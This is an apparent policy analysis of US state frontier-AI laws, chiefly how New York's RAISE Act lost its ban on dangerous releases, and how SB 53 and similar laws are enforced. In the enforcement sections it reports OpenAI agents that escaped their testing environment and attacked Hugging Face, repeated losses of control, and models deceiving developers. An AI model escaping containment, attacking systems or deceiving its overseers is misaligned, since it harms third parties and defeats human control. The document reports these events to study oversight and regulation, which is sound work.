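The Senate passed the bill on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, and the Assembly approved it the same day. A New York governor has ten days to act on a bill after receiving it, or thirty if the legislature is out of session. By custom, legislators hold a controversial bill until the governor asks for it. MultiState pointed out that week that Governor Hochul could wait until New Year's Eve. In 2023 she vetoed a ban on non-compete agreements, which legislators had also passed in June, on 22 December.

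The delay probably shaped the deal. In June there was no California law to copy, since Newsom did not sign SB 53 until 29 September. If Hochul had taken up the RAISE Act in the summer, she would have had to edit the ban or veto the bill. By December she could copy a statute that a fellow Democrat had signed and Anthropic had endorsed.

### The campaign against the bill

Andreessen Horowitz, which had opposed SB 1047, was also behind much of the opposition in New York. It backed the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that published a letter against the bill in June, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that by October the group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state. Most of that was in contracts with lobbying firms. Google showed the group's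 advertisements about the RAISE Act more than six million times.

Two trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress wrote that it lacked "a clear policy rationale" and any "demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". These objections would have applied equally to a version without the ban. Still, Transformer predicted in October that the ban might be among the provisions removed. People close to the bill thought that Hochul was unlikely to veto it after SB 53 but that industry pressure might weaken it.

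The bill also had strong support from labour groups, some start-ups and investors, and Geoffrey Hinton. One poll found that 84% of New Yorkers supported it. Bores said he had sent an early draft to the leading AI companies about a year before, and a second draft that December. Some replied in detail. He complained that the Californian venture capital groups spending the most against the bill had declined to suggest changes to its text.

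Both sides raised money for Hochul, so the fundraisers alone don't explain why she sided with one of them. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, and Tech:NYC, the local industry association, had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores held one that brought in $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that she had delayed acting on the bill to collect money from everybody. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations had "no impact on government decisions".

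The super PAC Leading the Future, a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums, was a more direct threat. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund it, and its organisers had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and the group's first advertisement attacking him and the RAISE Act came out in the same week as Hochul's rewrite, many months before the primary. In *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky quoted an unnamed person who had read the rewrite: "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." This person disliked the result and was guessing, and no public evidence confirms the claim.

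### The rewrite and the bargain

On Tuesday 9 December Hochul sent the legislature a copy of the bill with all of its text crossed out and replaced by language that followed SB 53 almost word for word. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* listed the ban among the missing provisions. Lapowsky explained that a company would have to publish the results of its safety tests but could still release a model that failed them.

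Lapowsky's sources described the offer as "take it or leave it", and one saw little difference between accepting it and a veto. According to MultiState, Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused her text. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes an early stalemate, after which she conceded several points. She signed on Friday 19 December. The table compares the bill she received with her proposal and the final agreement.

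| | Passed in June | Hochul's proposal, 9 December | Final bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to install appropriate safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| Written safety plan | Must set out protections that would reduce the risk | Describes the developer's general approach | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
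| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Smaller models distilled from frontier models | Covered above $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors also gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers, that will receive incident reports and can make rules. Cooley notes that California's law gives no agency a comparable general power to make rules. Gounardes told City & State New York that the result was "the strongest law in the country".

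The sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline they wanted, but most incidents now have to be reported only if they cause harm. Under the June text, the theft of a model's weights was reportable if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The New York Legislature's amendment counts a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the lobbying in both states, traced this change to 12 lines copied from California's law and said that it turned an early warning system into "post-disaster documentation". That is slightly too strong, because a developer must still report a model that deceives it in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

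The change to the test for which companies are covered was another real loss. The June text would have covered companies that spend heavily on training before they sell anything, as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is thought to be doing. The sponsors also wanted to cover Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenue. One of Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's office had "just let China off the hook" by leaving out a rule on distilled models.

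### What Hochul said

Hochul's main complaint in her approval memo was that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She then wrote that she and the legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications" (memo excerpt in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). These were published frameworks with standardised criteria, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a new office, and permission for developers to state in incident reports what they do not know about models modified by unrelated companies.

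Neither passage mentions the ban. "Clarifications" does not accurately describe a change that removed the ban and the safeguards duty and cut the maximum penalty by 90%.

The phrase "broad compliance obligations" more naturally describes the written protocols, test records and yearly reviews than the ban, and the remedy she described was a more standardised document. Her complaint about specificity could also have been aimed at the ban, since the June text didn't define "unreasonable risk". Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society had told Transformer in October that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". But if vagueness was the problem, legislators could have told the new office to define "unreasonable risk".

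The legislature doesn't explicitly explain the removal in the amendment's findings either. It says there that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", but the operative sections contain no general duty of care and no limit on the risk a developer may take. The legislature justifies the new law by saying that companies' voluntary disclosures are inconsistent, which is a reason to require disclosure but doesn't bear on whether to forbid some releases as well.

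### What the sponsors and the companies said

During the negotiations, the sponsors blamed the technology industry. "I know which side I'm fighting on," Gounardes wrote on X, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. After the bill was signed, he called the law "an enormous win" in a press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). In the same release, the two sponsors listed how the law went beyond California's and said that opponents had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill, but they didn't mention that the ban had been removed.

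Bores told City & State New York that they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". The outlet reported that the ban was among the provisions the sponsors had wanted but lost, and that developers would now only have to give a warning in their safety plans. The amendment actually requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a model, and that summary may be reassuring rather than a warning.

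OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law in comments to *The New York Times*, summarised in Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul for "reducing patchwork policy". Safety advocates were less pleased. The law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) records complaints that the amendments had considerably watered down the act, and Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the laws in both states "should be seen as the starting point".

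### One standard with California

The best documented motive was to match California. Hochul said at the signing that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, lobbyists had argued for uniform state laws so that companies would know what to expect.

Consistency with California is a good argument for matching its paperwork requirements but a weaker one against a ban. A company that has written a framework for California can publish the same one for New York, and two sets of definitions would add cost without making anyone safer. But SB 53 already requires a large developer to assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary, so a New York ban would have needed little extra paperwork. The added burden would have been the risk of a New York court finding the release itself unlawful.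 Companies had reason to fear that, but it is an objection to the ban itself and would apply even if California had one too.

Hochul also accepted differences from California's law when the sponsors pressed her. New York's law has a shorter deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations than California's, and it requires a fee and an ownership statement that California doesn't. So the aim of matching California better explains why her first draft had no ban than why the final text has none.

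Dayen reports that Tech:NYC wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law, SB 53, but Lapowsky's sources said that in talks with lawmakers the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. Hochul's rewrite kept none of that wording, so she went further than the local industry had asked. Other companies had been pressing for text closer to SB 53, and replacing everything was also the simplest way to get a bill that California had already tested on the industry.

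Newsom vetoed a California bill that contained a ban, Scott Wiener then wrote one without it, and Hochul adopted that text. If this explains the removal, New York lost its ban largely because of Newsom's veto fifteen months earlier, and Hochul may never have considered the ban on its merits.

### President Trump's executive order

On 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her rewrite, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of "50 discordant State ones". According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the administration could challenge a law such as New York's in court by arguing that mandatory safety disclosures are compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, or that New York is in effect regulating how companies run their models in every other state. Andrews adds that states could also lose federal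 broadband money.

The order came after the rewrite, but Trump had said that week that he would sign one, and Congress had spent much of the year debating a moratorium on state laws, so Hochul knew roughly what was coming. Some people were already proposing SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. If she expected a federal fight, she could reasonably have wanted her law to resemble SB 53, which had the best chance of surviving it.

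But the bill became stricter in the eight days between the order and the signing, when the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and the higher penalty for repeat violations. Hochul wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI", and Bores said they had defeated Trump's attempt to stop the act. Berman and Oberfield also saw the signing as an act of defiance.

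Dropping the ban would also have done little to protect the law in court. The compelled-speech argument applies to the disclosure requirements, which the bargain kept, and a ban on releasing a dangerous product doesn't compel speech. The argument about the law's effects on other states is more of a threat to a ban, because a company that cannot release a model in New York might not release it anywhere. A cautious lawyer could have advised Hochul to remove the ban for that reason, but there is no public sign that one did.

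### How hard the sponsors fought for the ban

The ban was never central to the sponsors' case for the bill. Bores introduced the bill with a memo listing four things AI companies should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's analyst added "don't deploy unsafe models" to the list himself, because the memo had left out the bill's ban. The sponsors officially stated that the bill's purpose was to "require safety reports". In New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), the press release on the June vote, Gounardes's office described the protocols, incident reports and penalties but not the ban.

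Bores's reason for writing the act also had more to do with holding companies to their promises than with banning models. He told Transformer that companies had failed to live up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and that some were releasing models without publishing safety information. Laws that make companies publish plans and follow them address that complaint directly. Transformer saw the ban as a way of forcing companies to follow their own policies, and the amended act still does this a little, since a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

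When Hochul allowed a few changes to her text, the sponsors seem to have used their influence on reporting, enforcement and detail. This is an inference from their public statements, because the bargaining was private. They may instead have asked for the ban first and been flatly refused. Either account would fit the ban's absence from both the proposal and the final text, and the lack of comment on it at the signing.

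Gounardes and Bores had little leverage. The Senate had passed the bill in June with more than enough votes to override a veto in that house, but overrides are rare in New York. Refusing Hochul's terms would most likely have meant no law that year. They accepted a law that they could describe as stronger than California's.

The legislature could still have kept the ban after Hochul signed the bill. She had signed the June text, which included the ban, and was relying on legislators' promise to amend it. MultiState noted that no law obliges legislators to keep such a promise, although no legislature had "dared to find out" what would happen if it didn't. Breaking the promise would have saved the ban but lost Hochul's trust in later negotiations, which mattered because she was changing roughly one in seven of the bills she received.

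Legislators kept the promise. The Assembly's version of the amendment, A9449, appeared on 6 January 2026, the day before the new session began, and the Senate's version, S8828, followed two days later, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08828* (2026). Hochul signed the Senate bill on 27 March.

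## Can the state laws now in force stop a release?

Three states now have laws on frontier models, and none of them makes a release unlawful because the model is dangerous. A release can still break these laws if it contradicts the developer's own published framework, lacks required documents or includes misleading ones, or happens before the developer has filed an ownership statement with the state. The usual penalty is a fine. An attorney general who wants an injunction has to rely on older, more general laws, as California's did in November 2026 when he sought one over how OpenAI tests its models.

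Only California's SB 53 is in force in December 2026. The New York and Illinois acts take effect in January 2027, but the Illinois duties that matter most for a release do not apply until 2028.

### What developers must write and report

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to recognise a dangerous model, the safeguards it applies above them, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. New York and Illinois copied the list almost word for word.

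These provisions require a company to describe its approach but let the company choose it. No state sets a threshold, prescribes a safeguard or requires a company to promise to hold back a model that fails its tests. A framework would probably comply even if it left every release to the chief executive's judgment after a review of the test results.

Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they deploy it. Every report must list basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. All three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which is narrower than the definitions in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. A company can therefore use a new model in-house indefinitely without publishing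 a report on it.

Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and they may be the only official warning before a launch. If a company finishes a model in January, uses it to write code for ten weeks and releases it in April, California's Office of Emergency Services could learn from a summary at the end of March that the model has dangerous abilities. The office could not delay the launch, and SB 53 doesn't expressly allow it to pass the summary to the attorney general. The New York Legislature did allow this and told the state's new office to consider it.

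Incident reports will usually come too late to affect a release, because most incidents are reportable only after they have caused harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer, which could happen during internal use, before any customer has the model. Illinois adopted New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and all three states require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

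Only Illinois requires audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees the developer's unredacted documents and reports any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send it to the attorney general.

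An auditor in Illinois therefore checks whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework is good. The audit might uncover a release that broke the framework, but probably months afterwards. Companies may also be able to avoid this audit, because Illinois lets a developer satisfy the whole act by meeting a federal standard that the state's emergency management agency has designated, provided that standard requires equivalent audits. California and New York offer a similar option only for incident reports.

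### When a developer breaks its own promise

Some companies promise not to release a dangerous model, and the duty to comply with a framework makes that promise legally binding. Suppose a company's framework commits it not to release any model above its biological weapons threshold until outside testers have tried for two weeks to get past the safeguards and failed. In October 2026 its new model crosses the threshold, and the testers get past the safeguards on the second day. A rival then launches a similar product. The company releases its model on 3 November and plans to fix the safeguards later.

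The release breaks SB 53, because a company can face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its own framework. The state doesn't have to prove that the risk was unreasonable or that anyone got hurt. The company can't defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith, since the act allows that defence only for misleading statements. In this respect a written promise would be easier to enforce than the dropped bans, because a court would compare the company's conduct with its own words instead of estimating the chance of a disaster.

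The company's second problem is the transparency report, which is due on the day of release and must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the steps the company took to fulfil its framework. An honest report would disclose the breach. A report that left out the failed tests would not comply with the law, and one that claimed the safeguards had held would break the rule against materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, a company that tells the truth about a dangerous model does not break that rule.

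Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and that office would still need to find out what happened. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a violation. But the act gives officials no right to inspect a model or to see test records on request, so an attorney general who doubted a company's report would have to use general investigative powers, such as a subpoena.

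Real frameworks are also less clear than the invented one. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous about when those safeguards applied. Any company that drafts its own rules can make the same defence, and the act sets no minimum for how precise a promise must be.

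### What the breach would cost

All three states scale the penalty to the severity of the violation, up to a cap. The table applies the caps to the hypothetical release as if it happened in 2028, when the framework duties in all three states will be in effect. It assumes three violations: the company broke its framework, left the failed tests out of its report, and publicly claimed to have complied.

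| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap for breaking the framework, if a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cap for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Most the company could owe for all three | $3 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| Share of $500 million in revenue | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Power in the act to order the model's withdrawal | None | None | None |

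The New York and Illinois totals are correct only if a court would count the second and third violations as "subsequent" even though they arose from a single release, and neither act specifies whether it should.

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold earns $1 million in about 17.5 hours and $17 million, the total for all three states, in about twelve days. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns those amounts in 26 minutes and under eight hours. If being first to market were worth even a few days of sales to such a company, the fines alone would not make it wait, though the publicity and the risk of other lawsuits might.

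An attorney general could try to raise these sums by arguing that the duty to comply with the framework is continuous, so each day the model stays on sale is a new violation. After thirty days the cap would be $30 million in California and $88 million in New York. The argument looks weak in New York, because the legislature set a daily penalty for operating without a filed statement but not for failing to comply with the framework.

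The penalty clauses in all three laws also apply only to large frontier developers, although all frontier developers must publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but no sales could skip its report and face no fine under these clauses.

### Changing the promise first

The company in the example could have avoided the breach by rewriting its framework before the launch. All three laws let a developer change its framework at any time. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and no state sets a standard for the justification, so a company could write that its competitors had already released similar models. It may also redact parts of the document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity,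 public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it removed and why.

Because the company has 30 days to publish the change, the public may learn of it after the release. If the company's executives deleted the two-week test on 2 November and released the model the next day, they could argue that the release complied with the framework as it then stood, even though they had until 2 December to publish the change. The attorney general could reasonably reply that a transparency report has to describe how the developer fulfilled its framework, and that readers would take that to mean the framework on the company's website. The old text, if left online, could itself be a misleading statement.

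A framework must also describe how the company updates it. If the company promises a board vote or a notice period before any change, skipping that step would break the framework. Promising such a step is one of the few ways a developer can make its other promises harder to abandon, but the law does not require it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's main public safety policy, shows that a developer can withdraw a safety pledge. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when the new version took effect. If the policy was Anthropic's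 framework under the act, the act required the company only to publish the new text and a justification by 26 March.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* may not have been its framework under SB 53. In December 2025 the company published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for the law and described the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. On that view, the law never bound Anthropic to its pause pledge, and the company could drop the pledge without any legal step. The attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever a company calls the document. A court might accept that, but the act also refers to "a frontier AI framework" that the developer writes and publishes, which sounds like one document of the developer's choosing.

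A developer could violate the law by breaking a firm commitment in its framework, so it has a reason to put its boldest promises in a separate voluntary policy and its safest ones in the framework. Keeping two documents is a sensible precaution for the company, though it is a problem for the public. The voluntary policy could still have legal consequences, because a company that left a pledge online after deciding not to keep it would risk making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

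### Filing a statement before operating

New York bars companies from operating without a filed ownership statement, and Illinois has a similar ban. Both start on 1 January 2027. One statement covers all of a company's models, so a new release doesn't need a new filing unless the details have changed. Companies renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

A company that ignored New York's rule would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill, which came before the version the governor signed, set the same daily amount, according to the Illinois General Assembly. A large developer could treat that as a minor expense, although an openly unregistered company would be easy to sue.

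New York's office might be able to do more with the rule. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can write regulations, including further reporting requirements. It could perhaps require companies to include their frameworks and treat a statement without one as incomplete, which would let it hold up a developer that was hiding documents. This would not stop a company that filed everything from releasing a dangerous model, since the act does not let the office reject a complete statement because it objects to the risk.

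### Injunctions under older laws

SB 53 mentions injunctions only for employees who suffer retaliation. New York's original RAISE Act let the attorney general seek an injunction against a release, but the legislature removed that power along with the ban. Remedies under existing law could still matter more than the fines, and SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the engrossed Illinois bill all state that they do not limit those remedies.

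California's Unfair Competition Law is probably the most useful. It covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and courts treat a breach of another statute as unlawful under it, even if that statute provides only a modest penalty. The attorney general could therefore argue that releasing a model in breach of a framework is an unlawful practice, and ask a judge to order the company to withdraw the model until it complies with the framework. The law also covers a company that "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so in the invented case, an attorney general who heard from an employee in October could have gone to court before the launch.

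The company would argue that legislators deliberately chose a fine as the remedy for violating a framework, though the clause preserving existing remedies weakens that argument. Amending the framework would be a better defence. An injunction based on a broken promise has little left to enforce once the company has lawfully withdrawn the promise, so the 30-day rule undermines injunctions as well as fines.

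New York's attorney general has a similar power under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which allows injunctions against repeated or persistent illegality in business. "Repeated" includes a single act that affects more than one person, so one public release might be enough. Illinois's consumer fraud statute covers only unfair and deceptive practices, so a case there would more naturally rest on misleading customers than on breaking the frontier AI act.

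A public nuisance claim does not depend on the framework. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safety. An attorney general could bring this claim against a release even if the company had published everything and made no promises. The court would then have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, much as it would have under the dropped bans, but without the definitions and exclusions in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. The doctrine is best known for cases about polluted rivers and blocked roads, and it might not apply to an AI model that has not yet hurt anyone.

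### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already opened a formal investigation on these older grounds. It concerns an attack in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, while his department continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law.

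Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute but not SB 53. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

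Two of Bonta's allegations, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that it misled the public about its safeguards, closely resemble SB 53 violations. The older laws he chose have obvious advantages for him, though he has not publicly given these as his reasons. They allow an injunction, and they cover ordinary harm, whereas a frontier AI framework deals only with catastrophic risk. An attack on one company, with no deaths and damage far below $1 billion, might not involve a breach of the framework even if it resulted from careless testing.

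The case also shows a gap in incident reporting. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would require OpenAI to report few of those incidents unless someone was hurt or the model's deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state learned the number only after it started asking, and it complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

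OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

The suit concerns testing, so a victory for the state would not take any product off the market, but it could delay future ones. If a judge ordered OpenAI to meet certain controls before testing its most capable models, the company could not finish and release a new model until it had met them. That might delay a launch for longer than anything in SB 53 could.

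Other states are trying similar methods. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. That request goes further than a ban on deployment because it would also cover training. At least eight states had sued OpenAI before California did, over harm they say ChatGPT has done to children and adults. Those cases concern a product already on sale, and their success would show how far general consumer law can control such a product.

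WXXI News reported in October 2026 that New York would require developers to register from November, before its act takes effect. The state's new office cannot fine anyone for a missing statement until January.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the state's attorney general must produce one on reports from employees. Both will contain only anonymised totals, so readers will see how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported them. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

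## Would a prohibition have worked better than disclosure?

A prohibition would probably have worked better than disclosure when a developer knows its model is too dangerous to release but is tempted to release it anyway for fear of falling behind a rival. The laws in force allow that release if the developer's disclosures are honest and its own framework permits it. In other situations, a ban has less of an advantage than its supporters hoped, because it depends on the same test results and candid employees as a disclosure law. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act contained both a ban and disclosure requirements, so the useful comparison is between disclosure with a ban and disclosure without one.

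Most of the arguments date from the 2024 fight over SB 1047. Three events at OpenAI in 2026 allow a partial test of them, though the evidence covers only one company and comes largely from its own account.

### Would a ban discourage testing?

A ban may discourage testing, because thorough tests could reveal a danger that stops a company from selling its model and create records for an attorney general to use. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, described the same problem with chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Victims had to prove that a chemical had injured them, so a manufacturer that never studied its product was often safer in court than one that had. Anthropic raised a related concern in the 2024 debate when it asked lawmakers to fix wording that might have kept outsiders from testing a new model.

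A hypothetical example shows how strongly a ban could tempt developers to skip safety tests. Suppose that 1 in 10 new models is too dangerous to release and that withholding one costs $300 million. A developer that tests properly and obeys the ban expects to lose $30 million per model. A developer that skips the tests releases every model. If the state discovers the danger by itself in 1 case out of 5, gets the model withdrawn and collects New York's original maximum fine of $10 million, the expected loss is 1/10 × 1/5 × $310 million, or $6.2 million per model. A guaranteed $10 million fine for failing to test would raise that only to $16.2 million.

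Developers have other reasons to test, such as customers who ask for results and the lawsuits that would follow a disaster. Both bills also required testing, and read literally, their bans applied even to developers who did not know about the risk. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that firms have good reason to investigate risks if they must pay for harm whatever they knew. But his result assumes that they do pay, and an AI developer would have paid only if the state could prove its case, mostly from the developer's own files.

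Disclosure laws also discourage thorough testing, though less than a ban would, because a company that tests less can publish a more reassuring summary. OpenAI nevertheless announced in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level in its safety policy. No law attached a penalty to that announcement. Under a ban, the attorney general could have used it as evidence against OpenAI, and the company's lawyers would presumably have scrutinised the wording. Nobody knows how much less candid companies would have been under a ban. Legislators could have reduced this effect by punishing a failure to test more heavily than an honest misjudgement of the results, but both bills set the same maximum penalty for each.

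### Open-weight models

Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, wrote to Senator Wiener in June 2024 that SB 1047 would discourage developers from releasing models openly, because they would face legal risk for what other people did with them. Fei-Fei Li and the AI Alliance made similar complaints, and Newsom publicly expressed the same concern before his veto.

The developer of an open model cannot monitor its users, cut off an attacker or take the model back, and other people can strip out its safeguards cheaply. A ban based on the risk that remains after safeguards therefore restricts an open model more than a closed one with the same abilities, and above some level of ability it would have ruled out open release entirely. The public would lose something as a result, because outside researchers can study an open model in ways that a paid service does not allow, and a hospital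 can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone else.

One reply in 2024 was that the bill would not have covered the open models then available. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than two-fifths of the threshold. That reply would stop being true as companies trained larger open models. A more lasting reply is that the bill deliberately burdened open models more, because publishing a model that anyone can turn into a weapon in an afternoon creates the risk the ban was meant to prevent.

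Disclosure can also achieve less for open-weight models. If a company publishes an alarming report about a closed model it sells access to, an attorney general can still try to get the model withdrawn. Once a company has published a model's weights, a report issued the same day can warn people but cannot help anyone undo the release. A ban therefore has the greatest advantage over disclosure for open-weight models, which the ban's critics most wanted to protect.

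The value of that advantage depends on how dangerous open models are. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. After its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI predicted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has some interest in making that prediction. If the prediction is right, though, the evidence that was missing in 2024 is starting to appear, and some of it concerns developers that no American state can easily regulate.

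### Does a state know enough to judge?

Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill in August 2024, saying that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were still in their infancy. Anthropic had made a similar point a few weeks before to argue that the state should wait until harm had occurred. Lawmakers then dropped the Frontier Model Division, which left the state with even less expertise.

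Supporters thought the state needed to know less than critics assumed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote that same August that the bill relied on companies' own assessments of risk and did not require anyone to get permission from a government agency. Because the state had the burden of proof, its lack of knowledge was more likely to let a dangerous model through than to block a safe one.

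The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives a better idea of what outsiders can establish. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents, including their written reasoning. The nonprofits worked out how the agents had cooperated and why they had joined the attack. The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. A court deciding on an urgent injunction would not have had that long, but 36 days is a short time to investigate such a complicated event.

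The investigators could do this because OpenAI gave them the transcripts, under an agreement that limited the questions they could examine. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, which a court applying a ban would want to know first. California's attorney general had subpoenas but complains of getting far less. So the harder problem for a state is access to information, which a ban would not solve. To enforce a ban, an attorney general would have needed stronger disclosure duties than any current law imposes.

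### Would companies elsewhere gain?

OpenAI's letter to Wiener in August 2024 warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener correctly replied that the bill was not limited to companies headquartered in the state, so moving to Texas would not have exempted a company. A company could have avoided the ban by refusing to serve California, but few developers would give up a market of nearly 40 million people to avoid a rule that applied only to unreasonably dangerous models.

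Trade groups that opposed SB 53 also pointed to foreign developers such as DeepSeek, and this is a better argument against a ban. Suppose California had kept an American model off the market because it could guide attacks on power grids, and a foreign company had published the weights of an equally capable model seven months later. Attackers would then have had the same help, and the American company would have lost seven months of sales.

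Californians would have gained seven months to repair the grid's software. OpenAI sees some value in that kind of delay, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to open the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers and then to a programme for defenders. A delay would help much less against a biological weapon, because hospitals and vaccine makers cannot prepare for an unknown pathogen in seven months. It would still postpone an attack, but the benefit would depend more on how many rival developers were close behind.

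### When rivals will not wait

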